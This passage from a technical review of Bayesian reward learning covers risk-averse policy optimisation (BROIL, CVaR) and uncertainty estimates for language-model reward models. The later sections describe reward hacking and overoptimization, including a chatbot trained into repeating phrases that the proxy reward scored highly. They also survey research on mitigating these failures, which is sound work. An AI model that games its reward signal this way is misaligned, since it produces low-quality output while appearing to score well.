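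They compared PreferenceEKF with MCMC on the last layer in 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and steering through a maze, with 60 questions per task. PreferenceEKF learned slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). It took about 12 minutes, while the last-layer method took 780, mainly because that method reran its sampler on all the data after every answer. On the one task where they checked calibration, PreferenceEKF's predicted probabilities were also closer to the observed frequencies than the last-layer method's.

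These results suggest that restricting the posterior to the last layer reduces accuracy only slightly, at least for networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The newer method's main benefit is speed when questions arrive one at a time. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as those used with language models. Its single normal distribution also suits one person better than a group with conflicting preferences.

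Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to learning from expert demonstrations and remove the planning problem in another way. Their method, QVIRL, learns a distribution over Q instead of over rewards. The reward then follows in one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′))

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Going from rewards to Q requires planning, but going from Q to rewards does not. The encoder trains together with the distribution over Q, so nobody has to choose and freeze the features beforehand.

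In 100 grid worlds, QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, about as often as those from a long MCMC run. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from pixels, using 20 expert demonstrations of each, and scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method without a posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. Bajgar and colleagues did not check the reward intervals on Atari, where no reference posterior was available.

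### Finding the features that the data neglect

Other recent work tries to identify which parts of the posterior to distrust. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that has learned from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about its distance from people. The usual posterior can then assign high probability to the wrong preference about distance from people, so the robot wastes its first questions correcting that error.

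Their method sorts the features by how well the demonstrations covered them, then edits a normal approximation to the posterior:

| Feature | New prior for its weight |
|---|---|
| Well covered | Keep the mean and covariance from the demonstrations |
| Relevant but neglected | Flat |
| Irrelevant to the task | Concentrated near zero |

Choosing questions by information gain then focuses the questions on the neglected features. The robot also tells the person which features to concentrate on. In simulations with a robot arm, the edited prior did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard approach with few questions. In a user study, the prior and these explanations each improved the learned reward.

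Adding an idle game to the Seaquest rankings worked in a similar way, but Brown and colleagues had to think of the idle policy themselves. A method that detected how closely time and score rose together could generate a query about it unprompted, provided time was among its features. Merker and colleagues assume a list of candidate features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which also looks for features that demonstrations cover poorly, notes that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn.

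Reward learning can also work without a prior. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider all rewards that fit the feedback equally well and plan for the worst one. Their algorithm uses this approach to decide which of two policies is better, and they prove how much data and computation it needs. Working without a prior avoids the effect of a questionable one, but it gives an implausible reward as much weight as a likely one.

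## Acting cautiously on an uncertain reward: BROIL and its policy-gradient version

Bayesian REX trained each policy on a single reward, such as the posterior mean. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that training on the mean is equivalent to maximising expected return. Two policies with the same expected return then count as equally good, even if one would be disastrous under a reward hypothesis with 10 per cent probability.

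Suppose a robot can cross an unfamiliar patch of floor (policy A) or go around it (policy B). Its posterior contains two hypotheses about the reward:

| Policy | Return if the patch is harmless (probability 0.9) | Return if it is fragile (probability 0.1) | Mean | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 |

A has the higher mean, but B does far better in the worst tenth of cases. The last column shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases. The Atari bounds used a percentile instead, which, unlike CVaR, wouldn't change if the outcomes beyond it became a hundred times worse.

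Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL), choose the policy that maximises

λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return)

The weight on the mean, λ, ranges from 0, where only the tail counts, to 1, where only the mean counts. In the example, A scores 7λ − 20(1 − λ) and B scores 5.8λ + 4(1 − λ). The scores are equal at λ = 24/25.2, or about 0.95, so B is the better choice once the weight on the tail exceeds about 0.05.

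The result also depends on how much of the distribution counts as the tail. If the tail is the worst fifth, half of it comes from the other hypothesis, so A's CVaR is the average of −20 and 10, which is −5.

| Cases in the tail | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | λ at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | −20 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Worst fifth | −5 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Worst half | 4 | 5.6 | 0.57 |

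### Bad luck is a separate risk

The returns in these tables are already averages over chance events, such as a wheel slipping. BROIL computes CVaR over reward hypotheses, so its CVaR measures epistemic risk. If the reward is known, a policy that wins or loses 100 on a coin toss has the same CVaR as one that always returns zero.

Other work applies CVaR to the chance events. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) does this with rewards learned from comparisons. Its method chooses optimistically among the rewards consistent with the answers, picking the one that allows the highest CVaR. This encourages exploration during learning, whereas BROIL is meant for choosing a policy to rely on.

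Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) show the difference in *Learning to Be Cautious* with a task that involves no luck. A program sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly, or 0.25 for asking for help. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward, then showed the program pictures of clothing. Their method repeatedly draws N of the networks and improves the policy under the k that give it the lowest returns. This approximates CVaR over the worst k/N of cases.

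With k = 1 and N = 20, the program asked for help on 89 per cent of clothing pictures, while a program that used a single network did so on about 2 per cent. It still classified at least 96 per cent of real digits correctly. But when the method optimised one policy for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help on at most 29 per cent of them. A network that is badly wrong about one picture may be right about another, so the errors partly cancel in the average.

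### Solving small problems exactly

BROIL turns the choice of policy into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. The unknowns are the numbers u(s, a), which say how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return under reward hypothesis i is then a weighted sum:

vᵢ = sum over states and actions of u(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a)

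The u values must be consistent with the environment's dynamics, so the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other states. These constraints are also linear.

CVaR needs an extra step. If hypothesis i has probability pᵢ and the tail is a share 1 − α of the cases, then

CVaR = maximum over σ of ( σ − (sum of pᵢ × max(0, σ − vᵢ)) / (1 − α) )

The best σ lies at the edge of the tail, and there the formula subtracts the average shortfall below σ. Replacing each max(0, σ − vᵢ) with a new variable zᵢ that must be at least zero and at least σ − vᵢ makes the problem linear. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the total of u over all actions in that state.

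Brown and colleagues solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. They cite an earlier method, which applied CVaR to chance events, as taking two hours on a grid of similar size. However, the linear program requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities.

### A factory and a gridworld

The first BROIL test used a fixed prior and no human data. A factory must decide at each of four stages of a machine's life whether to replace parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and defined the tail as the worst 1 per cent. The policy never replaced parts with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced them at the last stage and sometimes at the two middle stages.

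The randomness is a hedge. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Replacing parts returns −10 under the first and 0 under the second, while doing nothing returns 0 under the first and −10 under the second. Either action alone has a worst case of −10, but choosing between them by coin toss has an expected return of −5 under both hypotheses. This makes sense for a factory with many machines. For a single decision, the toss still ends in one action, and the CVaR doesn't include the risk that it is the wrong one.

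The other test used one demonstration in a gridworld with red and white cells whose rewards were unknown. The demonstrator kept to white cells, which suggested a preference for white over red but not how strong it was. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and calculated CVaR over the worst 5 per cent. BROIL had a better mean and CVaR than two earlier methods: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, and LPAL, which plans for the worst possible reward.

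That result is less impressive than it sounds, because all the methods were scored on the posterior that BROIL optimises. A fairer test would score them on a true reward that none of them had access to.

### The policy-gradient version

Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so nobody can list their states. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapt BROIL to policy-gradient training, which makes small changes to a policy so that actions with good results become more likely. Their method, PG-BROIL, repeats these steps:

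1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the trajectories under every sampled reward and average the scores to estimate each vᵢ.
3. Find σ by trying each vᵢ in the CVaR formula.
4. Give each hypothesis the weight pᵢ × (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)) if vᵢ is at or below σ, and pᵢ × λ otherwise.
5. For each action taken, add up its advantage under every hypothesis, multiplied by these weights. The advantage is how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour.
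6. Make actions with a positive total more likely and those with a negative total less likely.

In the floor example, suppose the current policy is A, with λ = 0.5, a tail of one tenth and σ = −20. The likely hypothesis gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the unlikely one gets 0.1 × (0.5 + 5) = 0.55. The unlikely hypothesis therefore has slightly more influence on training, even though its probability is only 10 per cent. The extra scoring takes some computation, but the robot doesn't have to make any additional movements.

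The weights are imprecise when there are few hypotheses. A hypothesis that is only partly in the tail should get part of the tail weight, but the published formula gives it the full weight. In one experiment, with seven equally likely hypotheses and a 5 per cent tail, the tail gets 2.9 times its intended weight, so the policy is more cautious than intended for the chosen λ.

### Entropic risk

The tail weights also jump when a hypothesis enters or leaves the tail, which can disturb training. Javed and colleagues therefore tried a smooth alternative, the entropic risk measure:

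−(1/a) × ln( average of exp(−a × return) )

The average is over the hypotheses, and a larger a means more caution. The measure approaches the mean as a approaches zero and the worst case as a grows. In the floor example, the better choice changes from A to B when a rises above about 0.024. The corresponding policy gradient weights each hypothesis in proportion to pᵢ exp(−a vᵢ), so a hypothesis gradually gains influence as its return falls.

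PG-BROIL was sometimes unstable with λ near zero, and Javed and colleagues suspected that the jumps in the weights were the cause. The jumps are probably not the whole explanation, since the smooth risk measure did about as well as CVaR.

If the returns have a normal posterior with standard deviation s, the entropic risk is the mean minus a·s²/2, and CVaR over the worst 5 per cent is the mean minus 2.06s. BROIL therefore maximises the mean minus 2.06(1 − λ)s, so λ and the size of the tail together set the penalty on uncertainty. For the heating controller at the start of this report, BROIL would choose the safer setting at any λ below about 0.95. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025), which derives similar rules for a normal posterior, concludes that there is no universal way to set the amount of caution.

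### Tests with fixed priors and with preferences

Three of the PG-BROIL experiments used fixed priors:

- **CartPole:** a cart balances a pole, and the reward is b times the cart's position, with b between −1 and 0.2. One unit to the left of centre, the mean reward is 0.4 and the worst is −0.2. In the centre, the reward is always zero.
- **Pointmass:** a simulated robot moves to a goal, with grey areas in its way. Crossing them gives an average bonus of 5, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is −500.
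- **Reacher:** a two-jointed arm reaches for a target near a region that probably gives a bonus of 2 but has a 10 per cent chance of giving a penalty of 2.

Lower values of λ led to more cautious behaviour in all three tests. But in the Pointmass test, the policy trained with λ = 0 had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. An exact optimiser could not produce that result, because λ = 0 should give the highest CVaR.

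The other three experiments used comparisons between demonstrations, from which Bayesian REX computed the posteriors. For TrashBot, a simulated litter-collecting robot, one of the researchers recorded the demonstrations and gave three preferences. For a version of Reacher with new layouts, five preferences came from the true reward. The baselines were behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions; GAIL; RAIL, a version of GAIL that is cautious about chance outcomes but not about uncertainty in the reward; and a method that learns a single reward from preferences.

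| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in the grey border | Reacher: steps in the uncertain region | Reacher: steps at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Single learned reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX (mean reward) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

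The last experiment used the Atari game Boxing, with three preferences that came from the game score. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, and the five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

Bayesian REX is the most informative comparison because it used the same kind of posterior without the caution. For Reacher, the demonstrations never entered the uncertain region, so the region's weight could be anything from −1 to 1. The mean weight happened to be positive, and the policy trained on it often entered the region. But the test counts any visit there as bad, so it can't measure how much reward a cautious policy would lose if the region were harmless.

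The TrashBot result is harder to explain by caution alone. The mean reward gave about equal weight to collecting litter and to staying in the white area. All the litter is in the white area, so the best policy for the mean reward should collect it too. Bayesian REX's low score therefore probably reflects training that got stuck, and PG-BROIL's objective may have been easier to optimise. In a separate run in the appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey border, so its avoidance of the border may be less consistent than it appears in the table.

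Javed and colleagues also report results for the best λ they tried, which was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing. Someone who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ that way.

TrashBot had 20 sampled rewards and a 5 per cent tail, so its CVaR was the return under the worst sample. The tail was also a single hypothesis in each of the three tests with fixed priors. These experiments therefore show that mixing the mean with a worst case can work, but they provide little evidence about averaging over a tail.

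### The missing zero and scale

The arbitrary zero and scale of a learned utility make no difference to which policy is best under one hypothesis, but they can change BROIL's choice in the floor example:

| Change to returns under the unlikely hypothesis | Means of A and B | CVaRs of A and B (worst tenth) | BROIL's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 and 5.8 | −20 and 4 | B if λ is below 0.95 |
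| Add 30 | 10 and 8.8 | 10 and 6 | A for every λ |
| Double | 5 and 6.2 | −40 and 6 | B for every λ |
| Divide by ten | 8.8 and 5.4 | −2 and 0.4 | B if λ is below 0.42 |

Adding 30 leaves the difference between the means at 1.2 but reverses the order of the CVaRs. A is still much worse than B under the unlikely hypothesis, but that no longer matters because both returns are now high. A change of scale can even reverse the order of the means, so expected-return planning can also have this problem.

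TrashBot may be a real example of the missing zero. If the robot is always in either the white or the grey area, adding the same amount to both weights gives a constant bonus per step, which can't affect comparisons between demonstrations of equal length. Javed and colleagues credit PG-BROIL's success to hypotheses with a negative weight on the white area, but the sign of that weight depends partly on where the zero is.

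*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales reward weights in two ways, either so that they sum to one or so that the weight vector has length one. The choice doesn't affect how options rank under one hypothesis, but it does matter when averaging over several. Switching from the first convention to the second leaves returns unchanged for a hypothesis that values a single feature, but multiplies them by eight for one that values 64 features equally. The PG-BROIL paper mentions both conventions, in different places.

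Financial problems can use a utility scale with both ends fixed, because everyone agrees that more money is better. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) sets every candidate utility to 0 at the lowest possible amount and 1 at the highest. The same approach may not work for a robot, because its reward hypotheses can disagree even about which outcome is worst.

### Regret against a baseline

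Another solution is to measure how much better or worse a policy does than a baseline under the same hypothesis. Any constant added to every policy's score under that hypothesis then cancels. Brown and colleagues call this measure baseline regret and use the demonstrator as the baseline. With B as the baseline, A scores 4 and −24 under the two hypotheses, B scores 0 under both, and the choice still flips at λ = 0.95.

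The drawback is that the regret version favors the baseline. If A is the baseline instead, A scores 0 and 0, and B scores −4 and 24. B's mean is −1.2 and its worst-tenth average is −4, so BROIL picks A for every λ, even though A is the risky policy. In the gridworld, the demonstrator had visited only white cells, so the regret version with λ = 0 avoided red completely, while the version without a baseline took a shortcut through one red cell. Relying on the demonstrator this way is sensible if they were careful, but misleading if they were reckless or never needed the shortcut.

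Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for a similar planner: the starting state, the average behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward was available overall. Average training behaviour worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, fix the scale as well. They give every candidate reward the same mean and standard deviation under a reference policy and assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with a known proxy. If the new policy beats the reference by m standard deviations on the proxy, its true improvement is at least

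r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(D − m²)

standard deviations, where D measures how far its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. With r = 0.8 and m = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 if D = 2, but the bound falls to −0.24 if D = 4. The guarantee doesn't cover policies that enter states the reference policy never visits, which is where an unfamiliar patch of floor would be.

Regret can also be measured against the best policy for each hypothesis. In the floor example, A's regrets are then 0 and 24, and B's are 4 and 0. B is the minimax-regret choice because its largest regret is smaller. No single policy serves as the baseline, but this approach requires solving a separate planning problem for each hypothesis, which Bayesian REX was designed to avoid. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when the true goal and a proxy require different behavior in a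 new environment, a policy with nearly the best expected value may still pursue the proxy, while one with nearly the lowest maximum regret can't.

### Planning for the worst reward

The maximin rule picks the policy with the best return under its worst hypothesis, however improbable that hypothesis is. Suppose the floor example also had a hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 10,000, under which A returns −30 and B returns −31. Maximin would then choose A, despite the 10 per cent chance that the floor is fragile. The worst-tenth averages would hardly change, at about −20.0 for A and 4.0 for B.

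With a sampled posterior, maximin also becomes more pessimistic as the number of samples grows. If the returns are normal, the worst of 20 samples is on average 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 2,000 is about 3.4 below. CVaR instead converges to a fixed value. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) similarly warns that worst-case planning may be too conservative when many utilities fit a person's answers, so it tightens some of the limits on the utilities.

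Maximin can still be useful when a missed danger would be catastrophic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. In their tests, the designer forgot to mention lava. A robot that planned for the worst sampled reward mostly avoided the lava, while one that took the written reward literally often drove into it. But they acknowledge that the cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold.

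### How much caution gains

The clearest recent measurements come from Bajgar and colleagues, who trained mean-maximising and CVaR-maximising policies in their 100 gridworlds. They inferred the posteriors from demonstrations using long MCMC runs, their own approximation QVIRL, and AVRIL, an older approximation whose posteriors were badly overconfident. A return of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best policy for the true reward. In the last two columns, all the policies are evaluated under the MCMC posterior.

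| Posterior and objective | True return | Mean return under the posterior | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| MCMC, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the accurate posterior, caution raised the tail average by only 2.2 points, within the margin of error, and lowered mean return by 4.4 points. With QVIRL, it lowered mean return by 16.8 points and left the tail average almost unchanged. It helped greatly with AVRIL, where the mean-maximising policy did worse than random behaviour. Caution may therefore be most useful when the posterior is poor, although an accurate posterior without caution did much better than a poor one with it.

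The best policy for the true reward had a worst-tenth average of −4.1, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and the best policy often went through the others, where the posterior allowed for large penalties. A risk measure can't be used to tell whether behaviour in unfamiliar states is good or bad.

For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. If someone told the robot whether the floor was fragile before it chose, it would earn 10 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, an average of 9.4. That is higher than the average for either A or B, and the worst case is still 4.

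## Uncertainty in reward models for language models

Chatbot developers use learned rewards on a much larger scale than robotics researchers. They train a reward model on comparisons of written answers, then use its scores to choose between answers or to train the chatbot. Even hundreds of thousands of comparisons cover only a tiny part of the text a chatbot could write, and optimizing for high scores tends to produce text outside that part.

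### From comparisons to a score

Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, with a label for the better one. A pretrained language model turns the prompt x and an answer y into a list of numbers, the embedding z. A new final layer turns z into the reward r(x, y). Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

−ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)))) )

The reward model is fit by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. A pair adds 0.20 to the loss if the preferred response scores 1.5 higher than the other, and 1.70 if it scores 1.5 lower.

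Developers use the finished model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself to maximise

average reward − β × KL

where the KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of its starting version, and β sets how strongly training discourages such movement.

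### How a search finds the errors

Suppose 99 per cent of answers are ordinary, their quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1 per cent are odd, such as strings of repeated phrases, and have a quality of −2. The reward model has seen almost nothing like them, so it gives them random scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Best-of-n selection then gives these averages:

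| Answers sampled | Score of the chosen answer | True quality | Chance that it is odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | −0.7 | 75% |

This is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising but the true quality falls beyond some point. Quality falls here because the largest errors occur among bad answers. If every answer's score instead had an independent standard normal error, the chosen answer's average quality would be half its score and would keep rising with n. A reward model that indicated where its errors were likely to be large could help prevent the fall in quality.

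Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, show an extreme case from reinforcement learning. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, the chatbot ended up repeating phrases about ensuring quality and integrity. The reward model used to train it scored this answer 7.1, while a larger "gold" model standing in for human judgement scored it −0.9.

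### Three approximate posteriors

A reward model can have billions of weights, so nobody computes its exact posterior. Each of the three main approximations lets part of the model vary.

An **ensemble**, the alternative from the Atari tests, can be several complete reward models or one shared network with several final layers. The mean of the members' scores is the reward estimate, and the standard deviation of those scores is the measure of uncertainty.

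A **Bayesian last layer** varies only the final weights, as in Bayesian REX. The Laplace approximation gives them a normal posterior with precision matrix

H = λI + sum over comparisons of p(1 − p)(z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ

where z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings of the two answers, p is the predicted probability of the result, and λ is the prior precision. The standard deviation of an answer's reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is large when the embedding points in a direction that few comparisons have tested.

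A **Laplace approximation over low-rank adapters** covers weights deeper in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million. Yang and colleagues train these weights in the usual way and then fit a normal distribution with covariance Σ around them. The variance of an answer's reward is then approximately gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights.

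| Method | What varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Random starts and the order of the data | Errors that all members share |
| Bayesian last layer | Weights on fixed features | Doubt about the features |
| Laplace over adapters | Small changes around one trained model | Very different models that fit equally well, and doubt about the frozen weights |

### The RewardUQ comparison

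Most studies of uncertain reward models use one method of estimating uncertainty without comparing it with others. *RewardUQ* compares four: an ensemble of 20 small networks on one frozen language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout. Brown and colleagues also tried dropout on Atari games.

The models started either from Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork versions of Qwen 3 that had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. Models using the adapter and dropout methods had at most 4 billion parameters because these methods take more computation. The three training sets had about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. All final tests used RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs on chat, safety and reasoning.

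Each method gives an answer's reward an interval, r ± β′u, where r is the predicted reward, u is the uncertainty of that reward and β′ is a scaling factor. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. For example, intervals of 1.4 to 2.6 and −0.3 to 1.3 give a confident prediction. The gap between the two rewards is then between 0.1 and 2.9, so the first answer's chance of winning is between 0.52 and 0.95.

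Accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly. A ranking score then combines accuracy with confidence:

(confident and correct) / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where a is the accuracy and the numerators are shares of all pairs.

Calibration error is measured on groups of predictions with similar stated probabilities. If the stated probabilities in a group average 0.80 but the first answer wins only 70 per cent of the time, the group's error is 0.10. A separate measure counts only violations of the bounds, such as a lower bound of 0.60 when the true frequency is 0.55.

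The Bayesian last layer had the best ranking score in most settings, but the small networks beat it on the 62,000-comparison dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that use frozen embeddings improved greatly when they started from Skywork, but did worse than the adapters and dropout when they started from plain Qwen 3. This makes sense because a last layer can't recover information that the embedding lacks. Gains in the ranking score diminished as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

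Calibration differed less. For the Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, calibration error stayed below 0.1 and the error of the bounds stayed below 0.01. Across all the models, the error of the bounds was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the small networks on the largest Qwen model.

The bounds' low error is only weak evidence that they are useful, since bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would have no error. The ranking score is meant to penalise such wide bounds, but it can penalise confident mistakes too little. Suppose two models each rank 80 of 100 pairs correctly. One is confident about 40 correct and 2 wrong predictions, and the other about 60 correct and 10 wrong. The second model scores higher, 0.44 against 0.42, despite making five times as many confident errors. This trade-off may be acceptable for choosing questions, but not for detecting reward hacking.

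The Bayesian last layer's uncertainty is also not quite a posterior standard deviation. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in replacing every p(1 − p) in H with one. The true value is at most ¼, so where the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviation is at most half as large as it should be. The printed formulas also have an opposite effect, increasing the standard deviation by giving the prior far less weight in the spread than in the fitted weights. This happens because the formula for the spread sums over the comparisons, while the formula for the fitted weights averages over them. The result can still be a good measure of how unfamiliar an answer is, but its size needs checking against data.

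### Choosing among three answers

The usual way to use the uncertainty is to choose the answer with the highest

mean − k × standard deviation

Suppose a chatbot has written three answers:

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | **1.4** |
| B, less familiar | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 | **1.8** | 1.0 |
| C, very unusual | 4.0 | 2.5 | **4.0** | 1.5 | −1.0 |

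The choice changes from C to B at k = 0.82 and from B to A at k = 1.2. If all three had the same standard deviation, the penalty would never change the choice. Under a normal posterior, k = 2.06 gives the same ranking as CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of cases.

With an accurate posterior and no special aversion to bad answers, k = 0 would be best, however many answers the search compared. In the earlier example, an accurate posterior mean for every odd answer would be −2, so the search would not choose one over a better ordinary answer. But Yang and colleagues use the ordinary reward model's score as the mean and only add a spread around it, so any inflated score remains. The penalty therefore has to compensate for a poor mean, and there is no theory for choosing k to do this.

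The arbitrary zero of the utility scale causes a further problem. Comparisons involve two answers to the same prompt, so they don't determine a constant added to the utility of every answer to that prompt. Suppose the model includes independent uncertainty about this constant, with a standard deviation of 3. The answers' standard deviations become 3.0, 3.1 and 3.9, and the choice at k = 1 changes from B to C, although the answers' relative merits haven't changed. Subtracting a multiple of the variance instead avoids this, because the constant adds the same amount to every variance. *RewardUQ* reduces the problem in its ensembles by penalising scores far from zero during training.

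*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a penalty for reward uncertainty from β, the strength of the KL term in reinforcement learning. The result is the entropic risk measure from the section on BROIL, with a = 1/β. For a normal posterior, the penalty is the variance divided by 2β, so it is larger when a smaller β lets the chatbot move further from its starting point.

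*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead weights each answer during training according to the estimated uncertainty of its score. A common training method compares several answers to the same prompt and treats all their scores as equally reliable. The paper reports that its weighting reduces reward hacking on three datasets.

### Earlier tests of ensembles and Laplace penalties

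Yang and colleagues tested their penalties in a simulation based on a design by Leo Gao and co-authors. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers, and a reward model with 70 million parameters was trained on those labels. A chatbot then wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers used the small model to choose among them. The gold model also scored the chosen answers, so the researchers could see when their true quality began to fall.

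With the ordinary reward model, the gold model's score fell once n was large. Subtracting the Laplace uncertainty helped considerably. An ensemble also did much better than a single model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. The standard deviation and the variance worked about equally well as penalties. The results support using both methods together, but the scores came from a gold model rather than from people. If the small model learned a bias from the gold model's labels, such as favouring long answers, this test would treat that bias as correct.

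*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of ensemble of reward models: those whose members shared a pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and those whose members were each pretrained separately. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles did best. Even separate pretraining didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same errors.

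### A reward built from non-negative parts

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to improve the reward estimate itself. Their reward is

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ measures how strongly one feature is present in an answer, and each Φ is that feature's weight, shared by all answers. Neither can be negative, and their gamma priors favour values near zero. This is meant to let a few features explain each preference and to shrink the weights of misleading ones. Variational inference fits a distribution to each θ and Φ while the language model trains.

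The table shows the percentage of pairs that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model ranked correctly after training on 40,000 comparisons. InfoRM is an earlier method that filters irrelevant information out of the embedding.

| Test | Bradley–Terry | Ensemble | InfoRM | Non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | 68.8 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3 | 72.2 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
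| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

On RewardBench, the non-negative model did as well with 1,000 comparisons as the Bradley–Terry model did with 20,000. Its rewards were also less correlated with length on pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted (0.12, compared with 0.49 for the Bradley–Terry model).

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two chatbots on the reward and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight benchmarks, but the individual scores in their table give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the larger gain comes from two benchmarks, one on reading comprehension and one on trivia. In a blind test on 50 prompts, two experts preferred the trained version of the first chatbot 51 per cent of the time and the original 31 per cent.

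These experiments test the whole design, including sparse features and the ban on negative values. They don't show how much the posterior contributes, because the comparisons include no version of the model with the same features but fixed weights.

### Learning a preference from examples in the prompt

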